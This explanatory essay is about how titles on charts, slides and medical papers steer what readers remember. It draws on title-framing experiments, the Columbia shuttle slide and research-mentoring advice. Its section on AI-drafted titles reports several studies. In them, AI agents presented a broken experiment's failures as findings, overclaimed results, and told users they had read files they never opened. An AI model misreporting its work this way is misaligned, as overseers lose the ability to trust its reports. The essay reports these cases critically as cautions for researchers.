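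*Frames and Slants in Titles of Visualizations on Controversial Topics* (Kong, Liu and Karahalios, 2018) used two charts that each support two opposite messages. One showed the Syrian refugees accepted by several countries, as a number and as a share of each country's population. The United States ranked third by number and last by share. The other showed the US military budget, which had trended upwards in constant dollars since the Korean War but fallen as a share of the economy. Each chart had two possible titles, each describing only one half of the chart.

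The 104 participants, recruited to resemble the US population, saw both charts. For those with a view on the policy, one title supported that view and the other opposed it. Everyone looked at each chart for at least 30 seconds and answered three factual questions about it. Later, with the chart hidden, they wrote down its main message. About 65% of these messages repeated material from the title. Of the 101 messages that favored one side, 77 favored the same side as the title.

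That last figure leaves out the messages that took no side, which were nearly half. With those included, 46% of the messages written after a title favouring the policy also favoured it, compared with 13% after a title against it. This is still a large difference, given that the chart was the same and only the one-line title changed.

Few participants noticed the slant. Between 80% and 89% rated the information as neutral, depending on how the title fitted their own views, and many explained that it was only statistics. A third could not remember either title, though many of them had written down its content as the chart's main message. One who had done so said "the title was not important enough to save to memory". A mentor could likewise remember a researcher's interpretation as something the plot had shown.

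No group saw a topic title, so the experiment shows that titles can pull readers in opposite directions, but not that a title naming only the subject would have given them a more balanced view. Asking readers for the "main message" also invites them to repeat the title. The titles had no significant effect on readers' opinions of the policies.

Kong and colleagues also asked 111 other people to write titles for the same charts. Without further instructions, they only gave the topic or posed an open question in about two-thirds of the titles. When they were asked for a neutral title, about 30% of the titles were still slanted. Kong and colleagues suggest that the writers' own opinions caused the slant, but the evidence is thin, because 26 of the slanted titles agreed with the writer's opinion and 18 went against it, a difference that could easily be chance. People seem to find it hard to write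 a neutral title even when they try, and a researcher who has spent a week on an experiment has more reason than these writers did to prefer one reading.

### Titles that don't match the chart

In a follow-up, *Trust and Recall of Information across Varying Degrees of Title-Visualization Misalignment* (2019), Kong, Liu and Karahalios tested whether readers would notice a worse mismatch. They showed 200 people new versions of the two charts. Half saw versions that emphasised one measure in a dark colour while the title described the other, which appeared only as pale dotted lines or bars. The other half saw versions that omitted the measure described in the title.

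| What the recalled message followed | Title's measure faint | Title's measure missing |
|---|---|---|
| The general topic only | 53% | 47% |
| The title | 34% | 32% |
| The chart | 14% | 21% |

People followed the title less often than in the first experiment, but still more often than they followed the chart. Between 72% and 87% of them rated the information as neutral. Even when the chart contained no data on the title's claim, people called the title appropriate in 60% of responses. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that they had no group with matching titles, so the experiment can't show how much the mismatch changed what people remembered.

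They call the second kind of title "contradictory", which is a little too strong. A budget can rise in dollars while falling as a share of the economy, so the chart left the title unsupported without proving it false. The same is true of "The model became more honest" above a chart of sycophantic answers.

The title had less influence on the budget chart. Among people whose title described an increase, 20% remembered a decrease and only 12% an increase. Kong and colleagues suggest that a trend is easier to see in a line than in a set of bars. For the refugee chart, people were also more likely to report bias when the title went against their opinion. If mentors behave the same way, they will check unwelcome results more carefully than those they hoped for.

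Later work also suggests that a clear chart can limit the influence of its title. *Quick-View Takeaways* (2026) describes a study of 50 line charts from *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal*, with titles classed as neutral, statistical or emotional. *How Does Title Framing Influence Pattern Identification in Line Charts?* (2026), a closely related paper, concludes that titles may affect which pattern people see at a glance, but that a striking shape may guide them even when the title offers little help. The charts seem to have kept their original titles, which makes it hard to separate the title's effect from the chart's.

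The strength of a title's wording may matter too, though less reliably. *Effects of title wording on memory of trends in line graphs* reports experiments in which people saw a graph, did a demanding task and then answered a question about the graph's values from memory. In some conditions, stronger or weaker wording in the title changed how they remembered the trend, but this didn't happen in every experiment.

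### Declarative titles on medical papers

Medical editors have a similar dispute about the titles of papers. Many journals forbid declarative titles, which state the finding, while a few encourage or require them. *Do declarative titles affect readers' perceptions of research findings?* (Wager, Altman and colleagues, 2016) tested the editors' fear that such titles make readers too confident.

In one experiment, 144 doctors and medical or dental students at lectures on evidence-based medicine or critical evaluation read two abstracts about Anticox, an invented drug for an invented disease called Green's syndrome. Everyone first read the same report on ten patients without a control group, which gave a baseline for how sceptical each reader was. The second abstract described a placebo-controlled trial with 48 patients. Half of the readers, chosen at random, saw it under the title "Anticox versus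 placebo in Green's syndrome", and the other half saw it under "Anticox reduces pain in Green's syndrome". A note after each title said that it was a randomised trial. After each abstract, readers marked on a 100 mm line how far they agreed that the drug was effective.

The declarative title did not increase their confidence. The average mark for the second abstract was 73.2 mm with the declarative title and 74.2 mm with the descriptive one. After adjustment for the baseline, the declarative group's average was 2.4 mm lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 mm lower to 3.6 mm higher. The study was small, but its results make a large increase in confidence unlikely, at least among these readers.

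This is consistent with the chart experiments, which measured something else. Kong and colleagues found that titles changed what people took to be the main message, but they found no significant effect on opinions in the 2018 experiment. Wager and colleagues asked only about agreement. A title may well direct readers to one finding without making them more certain of it.

The material was also different. An abstract describes its study in words, so a declarative title adds little to it, whereas a chart may have no other sentence that states a conclusion. The Anticox title was also a fair summary of a controlled trial, while the chart titles left out half of the data or described data that weren't in the chart. The doctors had come to a lecture about judging evidence, so they probably resemble a research mentor more than a sample of the general public would. But as Wager and colleagues point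 out, they may have paid little attention to the second title after reading one abstract on the same drug.

The trial is therefore mildly reassuring about takeaway titles that fit the evidence, but it provides little evidence about titles that don't, which may be common. Wager and colleagues cite Neville Goodman's survey of medical papers, in which 8 of 24 papers with a form of "prevent" in the title had found only that the disease became less frequent.

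### The Columbia slide

The best-known example of a misleading slide title comes from the space shuttle Columbia. During launch in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and struck the left wing. While the shuttle was in orbit, Boeing engineers assessed the possible damage for NASA and titled one of their slides "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". In engineering, a conservative estimate errs on the side of safety, so a manager could easily conclude from the title that the shuttle's protective tiles had probably survived.

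The title had some basis. In earlier tests, the engineers' model had predicted more damage to the tile coating than the foam caused. But at the bottom of the slide, the engineers noted that the flight condition was far outside the test data. The foam that hit the wing had a volume of about 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times the 3 cubic inches used in the tests.

NASA's managers decided that the strike did not endanger the shuttle. Columbia broke up on re-entry on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's 2003 report reproduces the slide with an analysis by Edward Tufte, a statistician who writes about displaying information. The board could see how a senior manager might read the slide without realising it concerned a threat to the crew's lives.

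Tufte also criticized the rest of the slide. The engineers split their reasoning into several levels of bullet points and put the most important comparison at the lowest level. They used "significant" or "significantly" five times, for anything from an error in the model's predictions to damage that could destroy the shuttle. The 640-fold difference would have been just as hard to find if the same bullets had appeared under a topic title such as "Review of test data".

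One case can't show that a better title would have saved Columbia's crew. The board found wider causes, including NASA's habit of treating foam strikes as a maintenance problem. The slide was also partly about the wrong material, because the fatal hole was in the wing's leading edge, which is made of reinforced carbon instead of tile. But the case does show that capable engineers can put a reassuring title above evidence that undermines it, and that including the evidence on the same slide may not correct the impression. Based on the slide's last line, the title could have been "The foam that hit Columbia was 640 times larger than our test pieces".

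### Titles drafted by AI

A slide title written by a language model is a very short summary, and summaries tend to lose qualifications. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They looked for three changes that make a conclusion broader, all of which are easy to make in a slide title. The examples here apply these changes to the invented experiment on polite corrections.

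| Change | Narrower title | Broader title |
|---|---|---|
| From a stated quantity to a whole category | "After training, the model agreed with 31% of wrong answers" | "Trained models correct their users" |
| From past to present tense | "Training on polite corrections cut sycophantic answers" | "Training on polite corrections cuts sycophantic answers" |
| From a description to advice | "Sycophantic answers fell after training" | "Train the next model on polite corrections" |

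A broader summary can still be correct. Peters and Chin-Yee checked only whether a summary went further than the original, not whether the evidence justified the broader claim. By their definition, "Anticox reduces pain" is also a broad claim, because it is in the present tense and gives no quantity, and the doctors in Wager's trial were no more convinced by it.

The models often broadened conclusions when summarizing. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion. Of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them, 65 did, and 80 did when the prompt asked the model to avoid inaccuracies. For full medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by human experts. The Claude models were an exception, as their summaries did not differ significantly from the original abstracts in how often they contained broad conclusions.

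These models are all well out of date, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones. Tests from autumn 2026 measured different failures, but they suggest that AI still has difficulty choosing and describing a finding. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye of the research group Epoch AI describe a pilot experiment run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit too low for the models it was evaluating, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. As a slide title, that finding would have been specific, numerical and accurate about the plot, and a mentor would have had to ask about the set-up to discover that it was wrong.

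Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, and that on research tasks the models struggled to pick out the key findings. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The agents achieved at most 15% of its gains, and Owen and Bye warn in the subtitle that AI "will claim otherwise".

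An agent's report can also exaggerate how much work went into a result. NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, asked 12 agents to review collections of code or documents and compared their final reports with logs of what they had done. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent left some files unopened. In about four out of five of those runs, it didn't tell the user, and it often claimed to have read everything. In runs with such claims, agents missed planted defects almost twice as often as in runs where they covered every file. A title like "No deceptive answers in 2,000 transcripts" is therefore justified only if the log shows that the agent opened all 2,000.

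### Keeping the title within the evidence

Most fixes for an overclaiming title are simple, but few have much supporting evidence. The easiest is to write the title in the past tense and name the model and the measure, as in "Training on polite corrections cut Model A's agreement with wrong answers from 48% to 31%". This avoids all three kinds of broadening, though none of these experiments tested whether it stops readers from generalising anyway.

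A precisely worded title can still mislead if it leaves out half of the result. One of the budget titles in the 2018 experiment described a fall "as a percentage of GDP", which was accurate but left out the rise in dollars. If a plot shows that sycophancy fell and that the model also began correcting users who were right, the title needs both findings, as in "Sycophancy fell by 17 points, but wrongful corrections doubled". Kong and colleagues found that some people write balanced titles like this, but did not test how such titles affect readers.

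Uncertainty can go in the title too, as a margin of error or a weaker verb. The experiments on title wording give some reason to think that a weaker verb leaves a weaker memory of the trend, but they don't show that readers end up with the right amount of doubt.

Readers can't check a title without evidence beside it, including the prompt and error bars that Chua and Hughes ask for, but showing the evidence is not enough. In the 2019 experiment, people followed the title about as often when its data were faintly visible as when they were missing, and in the Columbia case the decisive numbers were on the slide. A caveat that could overturn the result should be in the title or directly beneath it, in equally readable type.

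A mentor could also look at the plot before seeing the title, much as Alley and colleagues propose for hostile audiences. Kong and colleagues suggest hiding a chart's title for five to ten seconds, or asking viewers to write their own and compare it with other people's. They tested neither idea, and the closest evidence they cite is an experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which people who predicted a graph before seeing the data understood and remembered it better. In a meeting, the researcher could cover the title, ask the mentor for one, and then reveal the original. If the mentor's title is more cautious, the original may claim more than the plot shows.

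This takes time, and the mentor learns the result later. It also works only if the summary slide leaves out the finding. It is probably best kept for one or two results that will decide the next experiment.

For AI-drafted titles, Peters and Chin-Yee tested two remedies. Asking for accuracy made broad conclusions more common across the models they tried it on. Setting the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero instead of 0.7 cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%. Both results come from old models, and a title generated at a lower temperature could still describe a broken experiment. Before using an AI-drafted title, the researcher should check its tense, scope and numbers against the plot, and find out how many runs failed or returned nothing. In the pilot run by GPT-6 Astra, checking for failed or empty runs would have exposed the mistake.
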